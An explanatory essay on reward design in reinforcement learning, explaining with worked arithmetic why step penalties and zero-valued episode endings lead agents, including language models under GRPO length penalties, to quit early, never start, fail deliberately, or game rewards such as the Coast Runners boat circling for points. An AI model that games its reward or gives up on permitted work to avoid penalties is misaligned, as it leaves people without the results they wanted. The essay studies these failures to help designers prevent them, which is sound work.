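# Why penalties applied after failure can teach a reinforcement-learning agent to give up early, and how reward design avoids it

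## How a learning agent adds up reward, and what ending an episode does to the sum

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error, without showing it the correct actions. The agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training shifts the policy towards actions that have led to higher total reward. The designer decides what raises or lowers the reward, but the behaviour that produces the highest total may still be one that no one wanted.

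In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) recounts a coworker's attempt to teach an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. The agent learned to walk out because negative reward was plentiful inside the room and positive reward was hard to reach, so "a quick death ending in 0 reward was preferable" to a long stay. Irpan warns that the story is secondhand and that he has seen no video of it. It also includes no figures, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct with invented numbers.

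Suppose the agent loses 1 point each time it bumps into furniture and gains 10 for reaching the far corner. An episode is one complete attempt, and the return is the total reward over the episode. An episode with three bumps and a success has a return of 10 − 3 = 7. One with eight bumps and no success has a return of −8, and one where the agent walks straight out of the room has a return of 0. If the agent currently succeeds once in ten tries, staying in the room has an average return of 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.5, which is much worse than the 0 it gets by leaving.

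Leaving is still not the best policy here, since a competent agent would earn 7 by staying. But an agent's training data come from its own current policy, as Irpan points out in discussing other failures, so an agent that leaves at once gathers no further experience of the room from which to become competent. With other reward functions, leaving is the best policy however long the agent trains, and theorems on death-seeking agents give the conditions for this. Irpan's story could be either case, though his remark that positive reward was "too hard to achieve" suggests that the agent failed to learn a better policy.

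Most algorithms in robotics and games also discount, which means they give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −1, −1 and +10 on the next three steps add up to −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 instead of 8. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end. For example, a penalty of 1 on every step forever adds up to −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 for γ = 0.9 and −100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting also makes a penalty reduce the sum by less the longer the agent can put it off.

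### Why a terminal state counts as zero

At any point in an episode, the agent can no longer change the rewards it has already collected, only those still to come. The value of a situation is the expected return from there onwards. A terminal state ends the episode, and its value is zero because no reward of any kind counts after it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual convention, which treats the end as entry into a state that leads only to itself and always yields zero reward. This allows the same formula to cover tasks that end and tasks that do not.

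The effect of a zero reward for ending an episode depends on what it replaces. If V is the value of carrying on and r is any reward that comes with the act of ending, then ending scores better than carrying on exactly when r is greater than V. When r is 0, ending therefore scores better if the agent's expected future reward is negative and worse if it is positive. In the room r was 0, and in the invented example V was −6.5 for the unskilled agent, so leaving was worth 6.5 points more than staying, although no one had put a reward there. For the skilled agent V was 7, so leaving would have scored 7 points less than staying.

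All this depends on the agent being able to affect how long the episode lasts. If every episode ran for exactly 100 steps, adding a point to each step's reward would raise every return by 100 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. If some policies end episodes sooner than others, the extra point per step favours the policies with longer episodes. Designers often use this effect deliberately. In a maze where each step gives a reward of -1 and the episode ends only when the agent finds the exit, the penalty encourages the agent to solve the maze quickly. In Irpan's room, however, the agent could also end the episode without solving the task.

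The bumps in the invented example are a case of reward shaping. A reward that arrives only at the goal, which Irpan calls a sparse reward, gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, because it almost never reaches the goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define shaping as giving the agent some rewards on the way to a solution, not just for the final outcome. They warn that shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based" (roughly, each is the change in some score of the agent's situation, so that going in a circle earns nothing). In their example, from the game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a boat to finish a race and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under those rewards was to circle and keep hitting the same blocks. This is the opposite of the room example,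 because continuing brings the boat more small gains and it has no reason to finish.

Walking robots show a milder form of the same tendency, because designers commonly give them a small bonus for every step they stay upright. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent trained without discounting and without information about the time left. It learned to stand in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

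### When the clock ends the episode

An episode can end because of something in the task, such as a walking robot falling, reaching a goal, or quitting where the task allows it. Training software also ends episodes that run too long. In the walking simulators that *Learning to Locomote* (2020) examines, the default limit is 1,000 steps. Several of them also end the episode when the walker falls, but in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, only the limit ends it. Nothing happens to the runner at step 1,000, and without the limit it would have kept running and collecting reward.

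Whether such a cut-off should count as a terminal state depends on what the designer wants. Pardo and colleagues separate tasks in which the agent must do its best within a fixed period from tasks of indefinite length, in which the limit is only a convenience for restarting the agent often and giving it varied experience. They illustrate the fixed period with the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. Jumping with five steps left therefore brings a total of 1 − 4 = −3, while jumping with one step left brings 1, because the episode ends before any penalty. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. If the limit were only a training convenience, the penalties would continue after it, and at γ = 0.99 the jump would be worth 1 − 99 =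 −98.

A simulated one-legged hopper behaved in much the same way. When Pardo and colleagues gave it the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself ahead as time ran out. This "photo finish" gained distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. They also used a small grid where each move gave a reward of -1, staying put gave 0, and the agent had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or 20. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to go for a goal when it was close enough and otherwise to give up and stay where it was, which is the correct choice when too few steps are left.

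When the time limit is only a convenience, the agent should learn as if the episode had continued. Many algorithms can do this because they keep a running estimate of each state's value and learn from the latest reward plus the estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. They replace that estimate with zero at a terminal state but keep it at a cut-off. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it could then hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* also reports clear improvements, especially for HalfCheetah and a four-legged walker, which reached the time limit more often.

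The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a design note for a common library of training environments, distinguishes termination, an end that belongs to the task, from truncation, a cut-off from outside it. Many programs had ignored this difference. If an episode stops because a robot has left the permitted area, the note classes the stop as a truncation when the area reflects a physical restriction that isn't part of the task. Leaving Irpan's room could have fit that description. The learner would then have added its estimate of the future reward it was leaving behind, about −6.5 in the invented example. The coworker's program instead treated leaving as a death, so walking out scored zero.

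### Answers and tool calls as episodes

AI companies now train language models by the same method. In the mapping that Yang, Jiang and colleagues give in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. An episode is one whole answer, which ends at a special token or a maximum length. Reward is typically zero until the end, when a checker or another model scores the result. Episodes are longer for a model that uses tools, because the model writes, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), that loop runs until the environment ends it or it reaches a turn limit. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026),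 the model also talks to a user, and the attempt earns 1 if a database ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise.

A walking robot has to fall over to end its episode early. A language model can stop at any step by producing the token that ends its answer, which takes no skill. But the basic set-up gives it no incentive to stop early. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, which makes a correct answer worth the same at any length. With γ = 0.9999, a reward at the end of 10,000 tokens would be worth only about 37% of its full value when measured from the first token.

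*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large training run with no penalty for long answers. The developers rewarded the paper's first model, R1-Zero, only for the correctness of its final answer and for its format. Over training, its answers grew steadily longer while its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, length and performance both jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting off attempts that could have succeeded.

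The algorithm behind that run, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek still lists it in the model card for its V4 series. It is the main example of group-relative training, which does not use a running estimate of value. The model attempts the same task several times, 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. To calculate each attempt's advantage, the algorithm takes its reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that moving from single answers to long runs of tool calls changes only what counts as an attempt, not the update rule.

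If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail and score 0, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, a drawback that *RePO* (2025) notes for tasks that are much too hard or too easy. Suppose all four fail but small penalties for clumsy tool calls make the rewards 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The average is then −0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the attempt with no penalty has an advantage of about 1.41, not far below the 1.73 for the success in the first group. Dividing by the standard deviation has magnified a difference of only 0.1, and if the attempt with no penalty was the one that stopped soonest, training reinforces stopping early.

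Penalties of this kind are in current use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, distinguishes the task score from the reward after shaping penalties, and describes a separate penalty for repeated tool calls. Its figures show no sign of early stopping. Over 100 training steps, the tool-use model's score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%, and its average attempt grew from 13.4 to 19.3 turns. This is at most mildly reassuring, because the report cautions that the lengths reflect which tasks were in each batch and do not establish a change on any given task.

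Some versions of group-relative training also score the separate steps of an attempt, and in these, stopping is again worth zero. *DeepSeekMath* tested this approach on mathematical reasoning. The algorithm normalised each step's score against all the steps in the group, then credited every token with the sum of the scores from that point to the end of the answer. If an answer's remaining steps would score below average, its earlier tokens therefore get more credit if the answer stops than if it continues, just as the agent in the room did better outside it. Even so, scoring the steps gave better results in those experiments than scoring only the final answer.

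## Why expected penalties make an early end attractive

An agent gains by ending an episode whenever its expected reward from continuing is negative. In most tasks, that expectation combines a reward the agent may not earn with penalties it will almost certainly incur.

Let R be the reward for success, which also ends the episode. Let c be the step penalty, a fixed deduction for every step the agent takes. Let n be the number of steps left before the deadline, and p the agent's chance of succeeding by then. Suppose also that the agent has a free exit, meaning that it can end the episode at any time for a reward of 0, and that running out of time brings no extra charge. An agent that goes on until the deadline expects to gain pR and pays cn, so going on beats leaving only if

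pR > cn.

Continuing scores better than leaving only if the chance of success is above cn/R. With a prize of 10 and a step penalty of 0.2, an agent with 15 steps left scores better by leaving if its chance is below 30%. With 5 steps left, the threshold falls to 10%. Penalties already received do not appear in the inequality, because leaving would not undo them. For a given chance of success, quitting is therefore most attractive early in the attempt, when most of the penalties are still to come.

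The inequality slightly understates the value of continuing because it counts the penalty for all n steps, although success may come sooner and end the penalties. The expected penalty is actually c times the expected number of further steps. If every step has the same chance h of success, one more step adds hR − c to the expected return, so continuing is better than stopping when h is above c/R, or 2% per step with the numbers above. An agent can also continue for a while and stop later if its prospects get worse, which makes continuing more attractive.

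The agent does not need to calculate any of this. If quitting at some point has scored better on average than continuing, training makes the agent quit there more often.

### A plan that fails at step 5

In this example, the prize is again 10 and the step penalty 0.2, with a deadline at step 20 and no discounting. The agent has one plan, which works with probability 0.3, and it finds out at step 5 whether the plan worked. It can also decline to start, which scores 0.

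Suppose first that a failed plan leaves the agent in the episode until the deadline, still losing 0.2 per step. These losses are post-failure penalties, meaning penalties that arrive after the agent's plan has failed or become likely to fail. A successful attempt returns 10 − 1 = 9, and a failed one returns −1 − 3 = −4. The average is 3 − 1 − 2.1 = −0.1, where 3 is the expected prize, 1 is the penalty for the first five steps, and 2.1 is a 70% chance of losing 3 over the next fifteen. Not starting returns 0, which is higher, so the agent never tries.

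If the penalties stop once the plan has failed, trying is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the agent tries every time. The penalties on the first five steps are the same in both versions, so a designer who looked only at those steps would see nothing wrong with the reward. Without post-failure penalties, any plan with more than a 10% chance of success is worth trying, but with them the chance must be above 4/13, or about 31%, so a plan with a 30% chance falls just short.

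Suppose a plan that looks like a failure at step 5 still has a 20% chance of being rescued at the deadline. At step 5, staying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 15 × 0.2 = 2 − 3 = −1. An agent that can quit without penalty therefore leaves, giving up that chance of doing what the designer wanted. Without penalties after step 5, staying would be worth +2 and the agent would stay.

The table gives the best policy for each combination, with the average return measured from the start of the episode.

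| Penalties after step 5? | Free exit at step 5? | Chance of rescue | Best policy | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 | Never start | 0 | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Try, leave if the plan fails | 2 | 30% |
| Yes | No | 20% | Try, stay to the deadline | 1.3 | 44% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | Try, leave if the plan falters | 2 | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% | Try, stay to the deadline | 3.4 | 44% |

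The effect of an exit on the success rate depends on whether failure is final. When it is, the exit limits the agent's losses, so the agent now starts the task and the success rate rises from 0 to 30%. When a rescue is possible, the exit raises the average return from 1.3 to 2 but lowers the success rate from 44% to 30%. In that case, reward would rise during training as the agent learned to give up.

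### Stopping, hurrying and refusing

The example contains three behaviours that can look alike in a training log because all of them produce short episodes with little or no success. Distinguishing them matters because they do different amounts of harm.

When failure is certain, the probability of success p is 0, so any step penalty makes ending the episode the better choice for the agent. Stopping then is often harmless and may even be useful, because the agent gives up no chance of success and a new attempt can start sooner. It does harm if the agent is wrong that failure is certain, or if the designer cares about the rest of the episode for another reason. For example, a delivery robot that finds the address doesn't exist should still bring the parcel back.

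An agent may instead make a likely failure happen sooner when p is above 0 but below cn/R. This is early quitting, since success is still possible and the designer still wants it. The agent does not need an official exit. For example, a walking robot can fall over, and the agent in Irpan's room could walk out of bounds.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example of this in a model that generates an image, then checks and edits it over several rounds until it declares the image done. In the main version of the training, stopping on a wrong image carried a penalty of 0.5, and stopping on a correct one added nothing to the reward for the image's quality. Stopping therefore broke even only if the model was certain that the image was correct. In a comparison run, the developers added a bonus for stopping on a correct image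 and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an already correct image, which lowered the break-even confidence from 100% to 50%.

The model in the comparison run learned to stop too soon. In 112 of its 116 final failures, it declared an incorrect image done. Its final accuracy was 79%, against 82% in the main version. Both runs started from the same model and used the same prompts and random seed, so the change in reward is the likely cause, although one pair of runs is not enough to tell how much the three-point gap would vary. The new rewards raised the value of stopping and lowered the value of some further edits, which favors stopping just as a step penalty would.

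Finally, an agent may never start, when the expected penalties over the whole attempt outweigh the expected prize, as in the first row of the table. This is the most damaging of the three outcomes because the success rate falls to zero and, as in Irpan's room, the agent gets no practice. In the example, enough practice to raise its chance of success from 30% to 31% would make trying worthwhile.

The extreme case is a reward with penalties and no prize. R is then 0, so pR can never exceed cn, however skilled the agent is. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on combining penalties for an agent's conduct with a reward for the outcome, calls the result the "inaction trap". In its experiments, training with the penalty alone reduced success to zero on every random seed. The paper also warns against penalising unproductive steps, because an agent can most easily avoid them by taking no steps at all. It argues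 that penalties should apply only to things the agent does wrong, not to a mere lack of progress. A plain step penalty breaks this rule because it applies to every step, good or bad.

### What theory proves about agents that can die

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove the two extreme cases for a very general family of idealised agents from the mathematical theory of intelligence, the best known of which is AIXI. These agents maximise expected reward over all future time and need more computation than any computer can provide. For such an agent, death means that it stops receiving observations and rewards and stops taking actions.

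The theory behind AIXI predicts what the agent will observe next using semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. Their Theorem 5 shows that dying in this sense has exactly the same value as entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. Programmers usually give terminal states a value of zero by convention, but here the zero follows from how the agent's expected reward is defined.

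Two further theorems concern an agent that knows its environment's true probabilities and has at least one action that would certainly kill it immediately. If rewards are bounded, the agent will not take such an action when rewards are never negative (Theorem 7), but will take one when they are always negative (Theorem 8).

Both proofs rely on a fatal action having a value of 0. Every observation has probability 0 after such an action, so every term in the sum of future rewards is multiplied by 0. If no reward is ever negative, every other action is worth at least 0. At least one action is assumed to have a nonzero value, so that action must be worth more than 0, and the agent prefers it to death. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves the agent a chance of receiving another reward is worth less than 0, so death is the best option.

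Theorem 8 requires strictly negative rewards. If some could be 0, the agent might be able to stay alive with a reward of 0 at every step, and would then have no reason to prefer death. The theorem also rules out a prize, so it does not cover the whole running example. It does cover the agent once its plan has failed at step 5 and cannot be rescued, since every remaining reward is −0.2. When rewards have mixed signs, neither theorem determines whether the agent prefers death, and one has to compare the value of continuing with 0, as in the inequality.

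The assumption that the agent knows its environment is important. Martin and colleagues also study AIXI itself, which has to learn about its environment from a single life. It only ever observes its own survival, so under their assumptions its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows shrinks to zero, even if the true risk does not. An agent in ordinary training goes through thousands of episodes, and the algorithm learns from how each one ended, so the agent can learn that ending an episode early gives a higher return. In this respect it is closer to the agent of Theorems 7 and 8, although it has to estimate what that idealised agent knows exactly.

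The authors tentatively suggest that a designer might use the second result by deliberately giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so, before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own end would itself be a safety risk.

Nine years later, Hutter was more doubtful about this interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. It could equally represent ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. This is a serious objection to reading AIXI's beliefs as beliefs about dying. It matters much less when the theorems are applied to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the episode does end and the software counts later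 rewards as zero.

### Why adding a constant changes the best policy

The two theorems imply that an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 goes from avoiding death to seeking it if we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0. Apart from the borderline case of a reward of exactly 0, this happens even though the differences between the rewards stay the same. Martin and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because in a standard set-up without death, adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's preferences.

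This happens because the constant is never added to the terminal state. Ending the episode is worth 0 with or without the constant, while an agent that continues receives the constant at every further step. A large enough constant, positive or negative, can therefore reverse any ranking between a longer episode and a shorter one. If the designer represented death as a permanent state with its own reward, and added the constant to that reward too, the agent's choices would stay the same.

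In the running example, staying for the 20% chance of a rescue lasts fifteen steps longer than leaving and is worth −1. Adding 0.05 to each step's reward raises this to −0.25, and the agent still leaves. Adding 0.1 raises it to +0.5, and the agent stays. The agent's choice switches when the added reward passes 1/15, or about 0.067, per step, which is the same as cutting the step penalty from 0.2 to about 0.133, even though the task, the prize and the chance of a rescue haven't changed. Doubling every reward has no effect on the choice because it doubles both sides of pR > cn.

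Expected penalties can also favor an action that only risks ending the episode. Wyeth and Hutter describe a small environment with two actions. The safe action earns 1, while the risky one earns 2 but half the time ends the episode before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3. The risky action's reward is still one point higher than the safe one's, but the chance of ending the episode is now an advantage instead of a drawback.

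A constant is also about the simplest extra reward that fails Krakovna and colleagues' condition for safe shaping, because an agent going round in a circle gains or loses reward on every lap.

### When nobody chose the sign

A designer who writes a step penalty knows that it is negative. When an algorithm instead learns a reward function from human behaviour or judgements, the reward's sign may depend on arbitrary details of the software. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes a pair called EarlyTerm to detect this problem.

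Each task has three states. From the first, the agent always moves to the second. From there it can return to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. If it never moves to the third, it alternates between the first two for ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every state gives a reward of 1, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as it can. In EarlyTerm− every state gives −1, so it should end the episode at the first opportunity. The algorithms do not receive these rewards. Most of them must infer a reward or a policy from an optimal expert's demonstrations.

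Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times, for 500,000 steps each. The clearest results came from three implementations of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, an algorithm that trains a network to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. Two of the implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, because they prolonged episodes whatever the demonstrations contained. The third matched the expert on EarlyTerm− and did worse than random on EarlyTerm+, where it learned to end episodes early even though the expert always stayed to the end in the demonstrations.

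The third implementation had a termination bias, meaning that mostly negative rewards pushed the agent to end episodes early. The other two had the opposite, a survival bias. Following earlier work by Kostrikov and others, Freire and colleagues trace both biases to software that gives terminal states a value of zero when it should not. A termination bias can also make a weak algorithm look good, because in a task where ending early is correct, the algorithm scores well without learning anything from the expert.

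An algorithm that learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviour fragments failed differently. The implementation compared only fragments of equal length, and in these tasks all such fragments earn the same total reward. The comparisons contained no information, so the algorithm kept its randomly initialized reward function. Some runs reached expert level by luck, and others did no better than random.

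EarlyTerm has no prize to win and no skill to learn, so it isolates the sign effect almost completely. It is good evidence that the effect exists in working software, but we can't infer much from it about how often the effect outweighs a real prize in a larger task.

### An exit that costs something

In the examples so far, leaving has carried no penalty. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, includes a well-known problem in which a large enough step penalty can make an agent choose an exit that is itself penalized.

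The agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall on one square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Every square that isn't an exit has the same reward, and the chapter shows how the best policy changes as this reward varies.

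At a reward of −0.04 per step, the agent takes the long way round to avoid slipping into the bad exit, which gives −1. Between about −0.09 and −0.43, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of a slip. Below about −1.6, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes, shows this last policy for each square of the same grid. From the starting corner, the agent walks straight along the edge and into the bad exit.

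A rough calculation gives the figure of 1.6. From the square beside the bad exit, the good exit is one move further away than the bad one and worth two points more. If moves always worked, the extra move would be worth making for any penalty below 2. Since a move works only 80% of the time, the extra move takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the break-even penalty is about 2/1.25 = 1.6. This calculation ignores where the slips lead, but the full solution is close to 1.6.

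In the grid, the agent prefers the bad exit only when the penalty for a single step is larger than the whole prize. The usual penalty of 0.04 is about forty times smaller than that threshold. The threshold is high because the grid is small, the good exit is never far away, and the bad exit carries a one-point penalty. In the running example, the step penalty is only a fiftieth of the prize, but the agent still leaves, because the exit carries no penalty and fifteen steps remain. Whether a step penalty is small depends on the total penalty still to come compared with the prize and its probability, so one that works well on short tasks may cause early quitting when the designer moves to longer ones.

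At the other extreme, when ordinary squares give a reward above 0, the agent avoids both exits and collects reward forever. It takes a sensible path to the goal only for rewards between these extremes.

The same effect limits how a designer can teach an agent to avoid danger. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated environment in which death ends the episode without any reward or penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that death is bad. The method adds a negative reward when the agent's recent experience resembles dangerous sequences stored in a memory. Tying the negative reward to danger matters because a constant one would act as a step penalty and, since death itself carries no penalty, a large enough step penalty would make dying early the best policy.

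### Dying in order to gain

An agent may also fail on purpose to earn more reward, rather than to escape penalties. In the Atari game Road Runner, a coyote chases the player, a bird that earns points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that learning agents are known to discover. An agent that dies at a precise moment on Level 1 gets to repeat part of that level and earns more points there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

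The agent throws away a life just when it could have advanced because dying returns it to a place where reward is plentiful. This looks like giving up, but the agent is not escaping a stream of penalties, and it can still collect reward after the death. Dying and advancing both have positive value, and the agent picks the option with the higher value. Removing every penalty from the game would leave the exploit in place. Cutting the points available on a repeated level would weaken it, as would improving the agent's play on Level 2. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

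The two causes need different fixes, and a designer can often tell them apart by checking what the agent receives after the failure. If it receives nothing, and going on would have meant more penalties, the inequality explains the behaviour. If it receives a new life, an easier level or another try at a high-reward stretch, the likely cause is the reward for failing.

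## The case for withholding penalties once an attempt has failed

A designer usually adds a step penalty to make the agent finish sooner. Once a plan has failed for good, the agent has nothing left to finish, and further penalties can't improve the choices that led to the failure. They still count towards the return, so they lower the return credited to everything the agent did earlier, including its decision to start. In the running example, where the prize is 10, the step penalty 0.2 and the deadline step 20, a plan with a 30% chance of success was worth 2 without post-failure penalties and −0.1 with them. The agent could only wait during the last fifteen steps, so the extra penalties could only teach it not to attempt the plan.

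Without penalties after failure, the agent still has a reason to avoid failing, because a failed attempt misses the prize. The extra penalties also don't separate good attempts from bad ones. A sensible plan and a careless one that both fail at step 5 lose the same 3 points afterwards.

If this is right, the designer should remove these penalties, either from the moment a plan fails or for the whole of any attempt that ends without success. The first option can make the problem worse, even though it looks like the smaller change.

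### Failing to make the penalties stop

Suppose the step penalty stops as soon as the plan fails, and a failed plan still has a 20% chance of being rescued at the deadline. Apart from failing on purpose, the agent's only option is a slow plan that takes all 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.25. Its penalties total 4 points, so its expected return is 0.25 × 10 − 4 = −1.5. If the agent instead wrecks the plan on its first move, the penalties stop almost at once and the chance of a rescue remains, so the expected return is about 0.2 × 10 = 2. Training would therefore favour deliberate failure, even though the slow plan is more likely to succeed.

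Now suppose the designer deducts step penalties only from attempts that end in success. The slow plan returns 10 − 4 = 6 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 1.5. A deliberate failure followed by a rescue also returns 6 when it succeeds at step 20, but it succeeds only a fifth of the time, so its expected return is 1.2, lower than the slow plan's.

| Which steps carry the penalty | Slow plan | Deliberate failure |
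|---|---|---|
| All steps | −1.5 | −2 |
| Steps before the failure | −1.5 | 2 |
| Steps of successful attempts only | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The ordinary penalty in the top row ranks the two options correctly, although not starting at all would score higher than either. Stopping the penalty at the moment of failure reverses the ranking. Similarly, a robot penalized for using energy only while upright would have a reason to lie down.

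Applying the time penalty only to successful attempts makes the reward for success decrease over time. An attempt that succeeds at step t receives a reward of 10 − 0.2t, and any other attempt receives 0. The software therefore only has to check at the end whether the attempt succeeded, without identifying the step at which a plan failed.

The rule removes the incentive to quit under two conditions. First, a success must still have a positive return after its penalties. If T is the number of steps a success takes, continuing is worth p(R − cT), which can't fall below the 0 for leaving as long as R is greater than cT. With a step penalty of 0.6, a success at step 20 would return 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent would do better to fail at the last moment. Second, a failed attempt must score the same whenever it failed. If late failures score lower than early ones, an agent with poor prospects gains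 by failing early. If they score higher, it gains by prolonging the attempt.

This rule still rewards speed, sometimes more than the designer wants. A plan with a 30% chance of success at step 5 is worth 2.7, which beats the 2.4 for a plan with a 40% chance at step 20. The effect is limited, however, because a success keeps at least 6 of its 10 points, so a slow plan can lose only to a plan with at least 60% of its chance of success. An ordinary step penalty has no such limit, so quitting early can score higher than a slow plan that might succeed.

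### Length penalties that spare wrong answers

Developers of language models face the same choice when they want shorter answers. A length penalty is a step penalty in which each token is a step. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) describes the simplest form, which gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a fixed amount per token from every answer, right or wrong. The paper warns that a large penalty may make the model "collapse into overly short, incorrect outputs", as the continue-or-quit inequality predicts. At 0.0001 per token, another 4,000 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.4 from the reward, so continuing raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points.

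Group-relative training strengthens the case for exempting wrong answers from a length penalty. When every attempt at a hard question fails, a length penalty on all answers rewards the shortest failure, just as the small penalties for clumsy tool calls did. If wrong answers are exempt, they all score 0 and the group has no effect on length, so the agent isn't pushed to quit on the questions where quitting is most attractive.

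Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, use a rule of this kind. An answer earns 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if it overruns the maximum length. They then add a length reward:

correct answer: −α(1 − e^(−αδ)) × (L − m)/s

wrong answer: 0

L is the answer's length, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers in the group, δ is the number of correct answers, and α is a constant set to 0.2. The bracketed term containing δ makes the penalty stronger on easy questions. An answer one standard deviation longer than average loses about 0.16 if all eight attempts are correct, but only about 0.07 if two are. With eight attempts the deduction can't exceed about 0.42, so a correct answer always scores well above a wrong one.

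The −1 for overrunning breaks the other condition, because a failure at the limit is now penalized more than a failure before it. Suppose a model close to the limit has a chance q of finishing correctly in time and will otherwise overrun. Its expected reward for continuing is q − (1 − q), which is above the 0 for a quick wrong answer only if q is more than 50%. Below that, the model does better on average by giving the quick wrong answer. Tan and colleagues accept this drawback because about 10% of the model's outputs in preliminary experiments were abnormally long from excessive repetition, and they wanted to treat these as worse than ordinary mistakes.

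Tan and colleagues also noticed that, as a side effect, training can reinforce wrong answers. If three attempts are wrong and a fourth overruns, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. The average is −0.25, so the three wrong answers each have an advantage of about 0.58. A long correct answer can likewise have a negative advantage when the rest of its group is correct and shorter. They therefore cap the advantage of every wrong answer at zero and raise that of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive value in the group.

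With a model of 7 billion parameters, their method cut answers on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 9,913 tokens under plain group-relative training to 6,580. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.7%. On MATH-500, an easier set, answers also became about a third shorter, but accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.4%. The method includes other changes besides the length reward, so the penalty may not account for all of the loss on AIME. Tan and colleagues suggest that aggressive shortening may damage the complex reasoning that AIME problems need.

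A designer can also ensure that success earns more than failure by offering a bonus for brevity instead of a deduction for length. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer 1 plus a bonus that shrinks as the answer grows, and a wrong answer 0 whatever its length. In one setting, the bonus is 4 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. A correct answer of 400 tokens then earns 1.2 and one of 10,000 tokens earns 1.04, so there is little pressure to shorten long solutions. An answer that exceeds the length limit scores 0, like any other wrong answer. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model used 29% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME after training, with accuracy of 55.7% compared with 54.7% before. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, its answers shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, while accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%.

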